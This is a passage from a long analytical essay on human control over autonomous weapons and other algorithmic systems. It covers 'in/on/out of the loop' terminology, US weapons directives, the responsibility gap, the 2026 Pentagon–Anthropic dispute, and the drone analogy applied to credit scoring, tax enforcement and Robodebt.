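Most of the vocabulary for this subject still comes from two documents published within days of each other in November 2012. On the 19th, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, the same three positions the clerk could hold in the invoice office.

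A 2009 US Air Force plan had already predicted that people would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". *Losing Humanity* turned these phrases into a scheme that campaigners, lawyers and philosophers could share. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) still cites it for the distinction. Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor's role was too limited to matter in practice. It accepted that such weapons did not yet exist and called for a treaty to ban them.

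Two days later the US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), its directive on autonomy in weapons. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its stated aim was to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less damaging. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

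The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "judgment" means wider human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there and releases a weapon to spend an hour finding and attacking them has exercised judgment, even though nobody will approve the individual attacks. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban this kind of weapon, but the directive permits it after a review.

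"Appropriate" is flexible too, as the US government intended. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government explained that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable to a point, since shooting down a rocket over the sea calls for less deliberation than attacking a house. But it also makes the rule hard to break, because an outsider who thinks a weapon gives its operators too little say has no fixed standard to cite against the Pentagon.

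Even people close to the subject misread the policy. According to War on the Rocks, many inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to think the department had a secret stock of them.

A weapon's category also depends on how its owner chooses to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone. Its manufacturer, Anduril, has said it can complete a mission with an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. That puts a person in the loop rather than on it, a difference nobody could detect by examining the drone.

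### The responsibility gap

An investigator could describe and criticise what each officer reprimanded after the Uruzgan strike had done. Philosophers had already begun to ask what would happen if a machine had made the choice.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with the ordinary view that we may hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it. The maker of a lift is responsible for a faulty cable, and an owner who ignores the manual is responsible for the result. But suppose the lift learns where to send its cars from the traffic in its building, and one day it leaves a passenger stranded. The maker could not predict what the lift would learn, and the owner never told it to strand anyone.

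Matthias argues that programmers lose control in stages as machine learning advances. In a rule-based program, they can read the rules and find the faulty one. In a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights), no single line records what the system has learned. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make some mistakes in order to learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly to blame for a harm because no one controlled or could foresee what the machine did.

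Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it out but did not choose whom it attacked. Sparrow thinks blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. He believes that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

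The main reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing to deploy the weapon. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued this in a 2013 response to *Losing Humanity*. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a crowded town has made a criminal decision, even if a machine chose which people to hit. The directive likewise makes those who authorise a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the law.

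Sparrow had anticipated part of this. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery, although they can't know exactly where each shell will land. He thought holding officers responsible became unfair as weapons gained more autonomy, because officers would be blamed for choices that their orders did not determine.

Schmitt's reply seems right about reckless commanders, who may well account for most of the harm, but it is less convincing about careful ones. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one and break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible, since the formation the commander approved as the target no longer exists.

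Whether anyone is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does depends on what responsibility means. If it means blame, nobody is responsible when a careful commander's weapon does something nobody could have expected. If it means a duty to explain and bear the consequences, an army can assign it to the commander in advance, as Baum and colleagues propose for AI agents in general. The families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers would then at least have someone to question. Some writers consider this too little. Schotland cites Amos Guiora, a former commander of the Israeli army's school of military law, who rejects weapons with no human in the firing loop because they undermine accountability.

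### Opacity and autonomy together

Wood and Rebera use an example to explain why opacity and autonomy together are worse than either alone. In their example, security services use a learned model to flag possible threats, and nobody can predict what will confuse it. The model flags an unarmed person. If a guard has to decide what happens next, the guard can check the output by looking at the video, even though the model is opaque. The guard sees that the person has no weapon and does nothing.

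Autonomy is also easier to manage without opacity. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without an operator since the early 1990s. A commander who knows that it attacks radar emitters can predict its likely mistakes, such as hitting a civilian airport's radar, and keep it away from airports.

When the learned model is inside a weapon that fires on whatever it flags, both safeguards fail. No guard looks at the video. The commander can't draw sensible limits on the map because, as Wood and Rebera point out, the users may not know which mistakes are possible or why they would occur. If the weapon is out of radio range, nobody can call it back. The reply to Sparrow is also weaker, since it is hard to blame a commander for accepting a risk that nobody could describe.

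The paper is still fairly hopeful, arguing that soldiers with good judgment and a basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without understanding its inner workings, much as they rely on trained intuition elsewhere. This may help before launch, when an officer senses that a street is the wrong place for a certain weapon, but after launch there may be nobody able to act on that judgment.

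Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Searchers found a computer chip and cameras in the wreckage but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred from this that the drone had guided itself. Even if they are right, the wreckage may not show why the drone struck those people.

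### The rules in December 2026

The January 2023 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), appears to be the latest public text and retains the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the requirements, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent military need. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get an operator's input. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, it must be tested again.

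Congress learns more about this process than the public does. It is now notified of any waiver, and the law requires an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029. When lawmakers were drafting that reporting rule, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) noted that officials had said little publicly about which weapons had gone through review.

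A new version is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would make the standard harder for a future secretary to drop, but it would not make the standard more precise.

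Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a firmer rule that would legally require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to urgent defensive systems. Five seconds would rule out the most blatant rubber-stamping, but the Patriot crew had a minute and still fired on the Tornado. The exception for defensive systems would presumably also cover a Patriot.

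The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts. Meanwhile, the department wants a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

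International rules are further off. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among those opposed, and decisions under the convention require consensus. Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year treaty negotiation.

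The sharpest American dispute has been between the Pentagon and a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let its AI model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. Unlike Sparrow's objection, this one would disappear if the technology became reliable enough. The same paper adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any such AI model in an autonomous weapon.

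The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, partly because it accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes both rulings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

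Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. A fair argument for this is that soldiers should not lose a tool in the middle of a battle because a supplier objects. But suppliers are among the few outsiders who know enough to judge a system and also have the power to withhold it, and the directive removes that power. The White House leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use.

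The United States and China have both endorsed human control in general terms. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account of the talks called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent's description also did not specify how much involvement is enough, and it would cover the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready".

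## From 2012: The drone as a model for other algorithmic systems

In the drone analogy, a writer reasons about another algorithmic system by treating it like an armed or sensing drone. For example, two American law professors applied the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to bank loans while weapons experts were still arguing over what the terms meant. Within a few years, a philosopher had used them to describe tax offices, and a media scholar had argued that a smartphone works much like a drone.

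The drone was famous but hard to observe, which may have made it easier to use as a symbol. In Exposing the Invisible's *James Bridle*, an interview with the London artist and writer, Bridle points out that the first Google result for a picture of a drone was a hobbyist's 3D model set against some mountains rather than a photograph. Newspapers then printed it repeatedly. Bridle calls drones a "dark mirror" of the internet because both let people see and act at a distance.

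This is more an image than an argument. Other writers drew definite conclusions from the comparison about who should check an algorithm's decisions and who should be held responsible for the harm those decisions cause.

### Borrowers and the loop

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, examine software that rates people as borrowers, tenants, employees or likely offenders. Their main case is the American credit score, a number from 300 to 850 that predicts whether somebody will repay a debt. The firm now called FICO devised it in 1956. People can see their scores, but the scoring firms treat the method as a trade secret. The article mentions a credit card company that rated customers as worse risks for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs.

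Human rights advocates and computer scientists argued that a weapon with no human in the loop would break the law of war, because software can't adequately tell civilians from soldiers or weigh harm to civilians against military gain. Citron and Pasquale compare scoring systems to these weapons. Scoring systems also make damaging judgements about individuals, their designers care whether they predict defaults and not how, and people play a shrinking part in them. Citron and Pasquale conclude that nobody should accept a stigmatising score without understanding how it came about, and that a human reviewer must be able to respond to serious concerns about its fairness or accuracy.

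They acknowledge in a footnote that the stakes of war are far greater than whether a lender can charge somebody a higher interest rate. They keep the analogy anyway, citing *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Under that decision, how much of a hearing the government owes somebody depends on what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost. By this reasoning, a borrower deserves some protection, though less than the target of a missile, and the case for it gets stronger as scores affect more of people's lives.

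Besides the size of the harm, which the caveat covers, weapons and loans differ in how clearly human judgment improves on software. Campaigners want a person in charge of a weapon because people are better than software at judging whether a frightened man is a threat. It is much less clear that a bank clerk is better than a formula at predicting who will repay a loan, and supporters of scoring say that removing the clerk also removes the clerk's prejudices. Citron and Pasquale reply that people write the software and supply its data, so their prejudices can survive in the score. This is a good reason to adopt Citron and Pasquale's proposal to let regulators test scoring systems, but it does little to justify making a clerk approve every loan. Borrowers mainly need someone who can hear an objection and correct a mistake, which can happen after the decision because a bank can reverse a refusal.

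Citron and Pasquale reproduce the three definitions from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) but omit its warning that some supervision is too limited to count. One of the report's examples is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells and gives its operator about half a second to override it. The warning applies just as much to office work, where a loan reviewer with a target of 500 files a day is on the loop in the same limited sense as the C-RAM operator.

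Even weapons specialists used the labels differently. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) notes that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons both with and without a human on the loop.

### Danaher's tax office

Danaher took the scheme from Citron and Pasquale and applied it to government, using tax enforcement as his example. If a person is in the loop, software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. If a person is on the loop, the software constantly sorts through data and issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses by itself, and officials choose whether to follow them. If nobody is in or on the loop, the software does everything.

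The officials in the middle version have much the same role as a Predator pilot, who must act before the aircraft can fire a missile, so the weapons scheme would class them as "in the loop". They would be "on the loop" only if the software's orders took effect unless someone stopped them.

His choice is easier to defend for a summons than for a recommendation, which has no effect until an official adopts it. Suppose the software sends a shopkeeper a summons to appear in court in three weeks. She now has a legal duty to go, and she has to find a lawyer and someone to mind the shop, although no official has decided anything. An official who reads the file a few days later can only withdraw the summons, so that official is on the loop. An arrest warrant is harder to classify. Nobody is locked up until a police officer acts on it, but the officer may well regard it as an order rather than advice.

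The terms are hard to apply to other systems because they come from machines with one decisive moment. A weapon selects a target and delivers force, and everyone can agree that firing is the act to watch. A government may spread a single action over several weeks and offices, so anyone who describes a tax system as "on the loop" has to say which act corresponds to firing and what happens if the official does nothing.

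Danaher's example also moves the person from the end of the process, where a pilot gives a command, to the beginning, where an official in the loop makes a request. An official who orders a search for suspicious tax returns and never reads the results has less control than one who didn't order the search but reads every result before anything happens. Yet Danaher's version of the scheme would rank the first official above the second.

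In a 2015 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, before the paper's official publication in 2016, he called his own earlier distinctions relatively unsophisticated and proposed a grid to replace them. The grid divides an agency's work into four tasks: sensing (collecting data), processing, acting and learning from the results. Each task gets a number: 1 if people do it alone, 2 if they share it with software, 3 if software does it under human supervision, and 4 if software does it alone. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible kinds of system.

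Danaher says he would worry much more about a [1, 3, 1, 3] system than a [3, 1, 3, 1] system. In the first, people collect the data and carry out the decisions, while software does the analysis and the learning. The second reverses these roles, leaving the thinking to people. Both systems involve people and software, so the three loop terms would not distinguish between them.

The grid is an improvement, but it does not remove the original confusion. Danaher's example of supervision is software that analyses all the tax returns, after which a person approves or rejects the analysis. If the agency must wait for that approval, the person is in the loop and not merely supervising.

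A talk from late 2016, which the IEET also published, contains a better example. An online mortgage system decides "accept" or "reject", and a person can review and overturn the decision. The system can run without the reviewer, who is therefore on the loop in the original sense. But Danaher also widens "in the loop" in this talk to include systems that need a person to program them. That definition would cover nearly all software, including C-RAM. According to an expert quoted in *Losing Humanity*, C-RAM's human operators take part in the decision mainly through the initial programming.

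### From Agent Orange to algorithms

Changing people's roles in the control loop does not settle which of them should be held responsible for a death. In *Deadly Algorithms* (2014), Schuppli, who had helped develop methods for a United Nations inquiry into armed drones, asked whether the law could hold everyone involved in a drone strike accountable, and whether it could also hold the software accountable.

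Schuppli writes that it takes more than 165 people just to keep a Predator in the air for 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times (2011) gave the US Air Force's figures as 168 for the Predator and 300 for the larger Global Hawk surveillance drone. The people involved work in several countries. Gregory's *Drone geographies* describes separate crews near the conflict zone for take-off and landing, a control link that runs through Germany and under the Atlantic, and senior officers and military lawyers who follow the operation from Qatar. Schuppli adds to these the people who designed and tested the aircraft and the administrators who brought everybody together.

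Schuppli argues that other complex systems also have many makers, so people can no longer assume that one person can answer for each machine. Software that learns makes it harder to identify who is responsible, because it can change its own behaviour without oversight. In criminal law, prosecutors look for an individual who is directly responsible. For a drone strike, she suspects they might find nobody below the Executive Office of the President who was accountable for the whole operation, and the United States does not accept the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court.

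The figure of 168 measures the labour a patrol takes, including that of mechanics, so it should not be read as the number of people who help decide whom to kill. Far fewer people do, and after the Uruzgan attack an investigator was able to say what several of them had done wrong. But Schuppli's argument requires only enough people for each to blame another, and even half a dozen is enough.

She looks to tort law for a remedy, the branch of civil law under which people claim compensation for wrongs. Victims of toxic substances have used it where the harm had a long, complicated chain of causes. Her examples are the lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and over the 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. She admits that claimants in such cases have usually failed, and that these lawsuits were more about compensation than punishment or deterrence.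 The makers of Agent Orange settled with American veterans for $180 million in 1984, and Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, without claimants in either case having to identify a guilty employee.

That feature would help the families of people killed in a strike, if a court would hear them. Otherwise the comparison is not very close. Veterans struggled to prove that the herbicide had caused their particular illnesses. After a strike, nobody doubts that the missile caused the deaths, and the families need to know who chose the target and why.

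Agent Orange seems to me a better model for credit scoring than for drones.

If a faulty formula adds half a percentage point to thousands of people's interest rates, hardly any of them could prove that the formula, rather than their own finances, raised the rate. Such a harm, like an increase in cancers, is visible only across a large group.

Schuppli also wants the law to count algorithms among the agents that cause a death, and compares them with corporations, which the law already treats as persons. But a corporation, unlike a program, has money and directors. She concedes that prosecuting an algorithm alone would make little sense as punishment, and intends the idea as part of a plan to hold more of the people around it responsible. It could easily have the opposite effect. She argues that after American guards abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, charging low-ranking personnel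 kept responsibility from reaching anyone powerful. An army or a company might find it even more convenient to have software charged instead.

### Signature strikes and advertisements

Andrejevic (2015) considers the aircraft the least important part of a drone. He uses the word for any network of sensors that extends and multiplies the senses, covers a place continuously, and automates both the interpretation of what it collects and the response. He calls this combination "drone logic".

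A phone can fit the description. Andrejevic discusses MoodScope, a Microsoft project that inferred people's moods from their text messages, email, phone calls, app use, web browsing and location. The phone was always on and always with its owner. The researchers compared the phone's data with the moods users reported, and said that correcting the model over time had raised its accuracy from 63% to 93%. Andrejevic's example of the response comes from a company whose technology powered Apple's voice assistant, Siri. The company imagined an assistant that notices that someone asking about films is sad, and recommends a comedy together with an advertising campaign.

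Andrejevic compares signature strikes with targeted marketing. In both, somebody can select a person who fits a profile without knowing their name. (Schuppli wrote in 2014 that signature strikes had recently ended, but the January 2015 strike that killed two hostages suggests otherwise.) Andrejevic concludes that a divide is opening between the few who can use such patterns and the many people sorted by them. People can't give informed consent to the use of their data, because nobody can predict which details will turn out to matter. He adds that the users of these systems have stopped looking for explanations, since a correlation that works is enough for them.

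The Predator of 2015 did not fit this definition well. It extended the senses and could watch a place for a long time, but analysts interpreted the video and a pilot fired its weapons. Advertising software was already closer to automating all four parts, so Andrejevic's "drone logic" describes civilian systems better than the aircraft it is named after.

The comparison with marketing is also weak because mistakes in marketing do much less harm. A shop that sends vouchers to 10,000 people who fit a profile may be pleased if 200 of them buy something, even though the profile was wrong about the other 9,800, who throw the voucher away. No government could defend air strikes based on a signature that was wrong that often. The harm from mistaken decisions about insurance, jobs and policing falls somewhere in between, and his argument is more useful there. A privacy rule that protects only names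 does little for people whom a system can select without knowing their names, and people who don't know which of their habits count against them can't explain or change those habits.

### The people behind the machine

Some scholars of drone culture object to the word "autonomous" because, they argue, it directs attention to the aircraft and away from the officials, commanders and companies behind it, who remain anonymous. Even if a weapon could choose its own targets, people would decide where to send it and on what terms. Bloomberg writes in *Dancing to a Tune* that a drone is usually no more automated than a Boeing 747 and that roughly 200 people guide and maintain each Reaper patrol. Bridle observes that the public asks fewer moral questions about a killing if a robot seems to have done it.

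This is right about the Predator and the Reaper, and Human Rights Watch, which worried mainly about later systems, would have agreed. But identifying the people behind a system does not give them time to intervene. Everyone at Knight Capital knew whose software was trading, and the company still could not stop it in time. Publishing the name of every official involved in a strike would greatly improve accountability, but it would not help an operator who has half a second to use a veto.

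David Mindell, an engineer and historian of engineering at MIT, made a related objection in Time. He wrote that even a supposedly autonomous drone carries out instructions that a person prepared "somewhere up the line", so people who dislike what it does dislike human behaviour and should deal with it as such. Samuel had given Wiener much the same answer in 1960. Mindell considers a modern airliner a kind of drone too, since the autopilot flies it for much of the journey while the pilots monitor. He recommends that the behaviours and policies people build into these machines be as transparent as possible and not hidden behind corporate firewalls.

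The best reply is that people did write the instructions, but this doesn't identify anyone to hold responsible. Schuppli's point about the number of authors supports this reply. *Losing Humanity* repeats Sparrow's doubts about blaming the programmer or the commander, and extends them to the manufacturer. A bank using a learned model could publish every instruction and still be unable to explain why the model refused a particular applicant.

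Mindell's remedy therefore works against secrecy but not complexity. His argument about policy is stronger, because people decide whether to use a score to choose tenants and how many mistaken refusals to tolerate, and they could explain those decisions publicly however obscure the model is.

### Where drones and software agents differ

A drone's control station can be more than 7,000 miles from the aircraft, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drone Primer* (2014). Even so, drone crews sometimes watch the same people for hours or days. A bank may be on the same street as the person whose loan it refuses, but its scoring system receives only columns of data, and perhaps no employee ever looks at the applicant. If distance matters because it keeps decision-makers ignorant, the bank may be more distant from the applicant than a drone crew is from the people it watches.

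The Predator is a poor model for algorithmic systems that act quickly, because it is a slow aircraft that can circle for most of a day, which gives its crew and commanders time to talk. C-RAM is more like a trading program, but even C-RAM is slow compared with Knight's router, which made about 750 trades in the half-second that a C-RAM operator has to react. In credit scoring, the computer produces a number almost instantly, but the lender can wait a week before acting on it.

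Drones are also much harder to multiply than software that scores people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) reports that daily US drone patrols rose from five in 2004 to 65 in 2014, and that each patrol could observe one spot for 24 hours. At 168 people per patrol, 65 patrols would have needed about 11,000 people. In 2011 the Air Force was already short of pilots, analysts and mechanics. A company that wants to score another million people needs more computers but hardly any more staff.

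This affects the pattern of mistakes as well as their number. One tired crew may misread a video while another crew reads its own correctly, but a scoring formula makes the same mistake about everyone with the same data. Citron and Pasquale imagine a system that finds a link between saving money and financial distress, and so raises interest rates for people who buy generic products instead of branded ones. Every such shopper would be charged the higher rate, with no second formula to produce a different result.

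Both kinds of system involve secrecy, but a drone is harder to hide because it needs a runway and its missile leaves wreckage and witnesses. Bridle recalls that the American and Pakistani governments denied for years that Predators were based in Pakistan, until satellite pictures from 2004 appeared on Google Earth showing the aircraft at an air base. A biased formula leaves no such physical evidence, and a refused applicant would need the records of thousands of other people to find a pattern. But applicants usually know that they have been refused and can often see their score, while people on a government's list of targets may learn nothing before the strike.

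The stakes differ as much as Citron and Pasquale's footnote suggests. A bank can apologise and grant the loan, but nobody can undo a death. Smaller harms can still accumulate on one person. Somebody whose data contain an error may lose a loan, then a flat, then a job, as different organisations buy the same bad information. The bank's reviewer sees only the bank's own decision.

The most important difference may be that a loan applicant can tell the bank it has confused her with somebody of the same name, while a man under a drone cannot tell the pilot he is a farmer. The applicant is also probably the person best placed to notice the mistake. When Citron and Pasquale wrote, American law helped her only in part, because it covered the accuracy of credit histories but not how firms turned them into scores. Their article proposes audit trails showing people how a system used their information,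 and interactive models showing how a change in their circumstances would affect their score.

The loop scheme leaves out the applicant because it covers only the machine and the people who operate it. That is understandable for a weapon, since its target has no chance to appeal. But someone who applies the scheme unchanged to banks or tax offices may spend a lot of effort on the clerk's position and overlook the applicant, who has both the knowledge and the motive to find the mistake.

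### What the analogy led its authors to expect

Several of these writers made predictions or described trends they expected to continue. The right-hand column lists evidence that would count against each one.

| Source | Expectation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Citron and Pasquale | Scoring will lose its human "middleman" and affect more and more of people's lives | People go on making these judgements, or scores stay largely within credit |
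| Danaher | People may remain in or on the loop but be poorly equipped to second-guess software they cannot interpret | Reviewers regularly catch such software's mistakes |
| Schuppli | Machines will do most of the work of war, including calculating who can legally be killed, under inadequate laws | People keep choosing targets, or courts find ways to assign responsibility |
| Andrejevic | Only a few will have access to useful knowledge from data, and automation will displace people from acting as well as sensing | Powerful tools for analysis become widely available, or people keep control of the response |
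| Human Rights Watch, citing military and robotics experts | Fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years of 2012 | None exists by 2042 |
| Bridle | Current military technology shows what civilians will have in a decade or two | Civilian technology comes first and armies adopt it |

Bridle's prediction already looks doubtful for AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because the armed forces wanted to use a commercial company's model on their own terms.

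Citron and Pasquale expected people to disappear from the process, while Danaher thought that they might stay and be of little use. The second prediction can easily come true without the first. A welfare office might employ a clerk to approve every decision, and the clerk might approve them all because nobody can explain the software's reasons. Anyone who only counted the humans in the loop would conclude that both warnings had been wrong, even though Danaher's had come true.

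## 2015–2021: Public decisions that people could not contest

In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, most people's inability to read code, and the scale and complexity of models that learn from data.

Companies keep software secret to stay ahead of competitors, and public agencies do so to stop people from cheating the system. A law can require them to disclose it, either to everyone or to an auditor who must keep it confidential. Teaching more people to program would not solve the problem of secrecy, because they still could not see the code.

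Publishing an algorithm's code does not by itself help most of the people it affects, because they can't read it. Burrell recommends wider education in programming, but that is slow. A claimant with a debt due next month would do better with an explanation in plain language, or an adviser who can read the code.

Even an expert who has all the files may be unable to understand how a learned model reaches its decisions. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that gives each word a numerical weight and adds up the weights in a message. Anyone can look up a word's weight, but the verdict depends on the sum of many weights, few of which mean much by themselves. Neither disclosure nor education solves this problem. An agency can use a simpler model, though it may be less accurate. It can leave the model unexplained and test its results, for example by feeding it pairs of applications that differ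 in one detail. Or it can keep such models out of decisions for which it owes people a reason.

### Danaher's argument about legitimacy

Danaher argues that a government owes people such reasons even if its software decides well. He modelled this argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund.

Governments tax and imprison people, and a procedure for making such decisions is legitimate if it gives the government the right to impose them. Estlund assumes that some decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them. Some people will be better than the rest at recognising the good ones. If good results make a procedure legitimate, putting those people in charge should make it more legitimate. This argument leads to rule by the knowledgeable, or "epistocracy".

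Estlund rejects that conclusion. He holds that a government must justify its procedures with reasons that the people subject to them can understand, and experts may have no such reasons to offer because they may know more than they can explain.

Danaher considers decisions made by software instead of experts. For example, a tax agency might adopt a program because it finds more evaders than inspectors do, then replace it with more complex programs until nobody can understand how they identify evaders. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits their chances of doing either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy and calls the threat "algocracy".

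Danaher thinks that respecting citizens as equals requires letting taxpayers examine and challenge the factors the program uses, though not every line of code. Knowing only that it picks likely evaders would not be enough. He draws a comparison with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with room, so that unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that courts and tax offices could come to depend on software in the same way.

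He also believes that both procedure and results count towards legitimacy, so an opaque system might still be better than the alternatives even though it loses some legitimacy.

People could resist by refusing to let governments use such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, because data-collecting devices are everywhere and people stop noticing them. He also doubts that it is right, because tax agencies are often short of staff and the money that evaders owe would pay for public services. In some fields, algorithms already predict better than human experts. Zarsky argues that limiting officials' discretion protects minorities from their prejudices. Danaher shares Citron and Pasquale's doubts about this, but he thinks careful designers could reduce the problem.

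The alternative is to accommodate the systems by finding a way for people to keep taking part. The obvious way is human review, which European law already required for some automated decisions. But a reviewer can do little with a model that nobody understands. If the law permits only models that experts understand, citizens and even judges will have to trust the experts' account of what the models do, which raises Estlund's problem again.

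Danaher therefore looks for ways to strengthen citizens themselves. Drugs or implants might sharpen their thinking, but a modest improvement would not let anyone follow a calculation over billions of data points. Citizens could gather evidence by recording their dealings with officials, but they still would not understand the software. An AI assistant could explain the government's systems to each citizen, but somebody else would have to build it, and citizens might end up just doing what it recommended. Danaher notes that in the human-computer chess teams of the time, a top player could be a handicap because he was too inclined to second-guess the computer.

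The best he can offer is a law restricting governments to systems that the ablest people can follow, combined with enhancement to bring everyone else up to their level. He is not hopeful that the enhancement will arrive in time, and it is hard to disagree with him on this point.

### Human officials are opaque too

Perhaps no government has ever met Danaher's standard. A caseworker who turns down a disability claim may be influenced by tiredness or the claimant's accent, yet sincerely give another reason. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics demand more transparency from software than from people. Nobody examines a judge's brain to understand a ruling. In some ways a model is easier to examine than a judge, because researchers can run it on thousands of invented cases.

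Danaher considers a similar reply, that citizens already defer to experts they can't follow. He answers that this deference is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why a tired caseworker's decision should be more legitimate than an accurate model's.

A better answer is that the law requires officials to give a reason that the claimant can dispute, such as "you earned too much in March", but not to reveal what went on in their heads. The claimant can produce a March payslip, and a tribunal can check it, even if the caseworker's real motive was a bad mood. By this standard, an agency may use an opaque model to decide which files to open, as long as a person then finds an independent ground for any decision against the claimant. The reply is therefore an argument against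 demanding to understand how every decision came about, but not against demanding a reason that people can contest.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not give people such a reason, although its software was simple. The government started the scheme in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. The software did little more than divide a year's total by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings.

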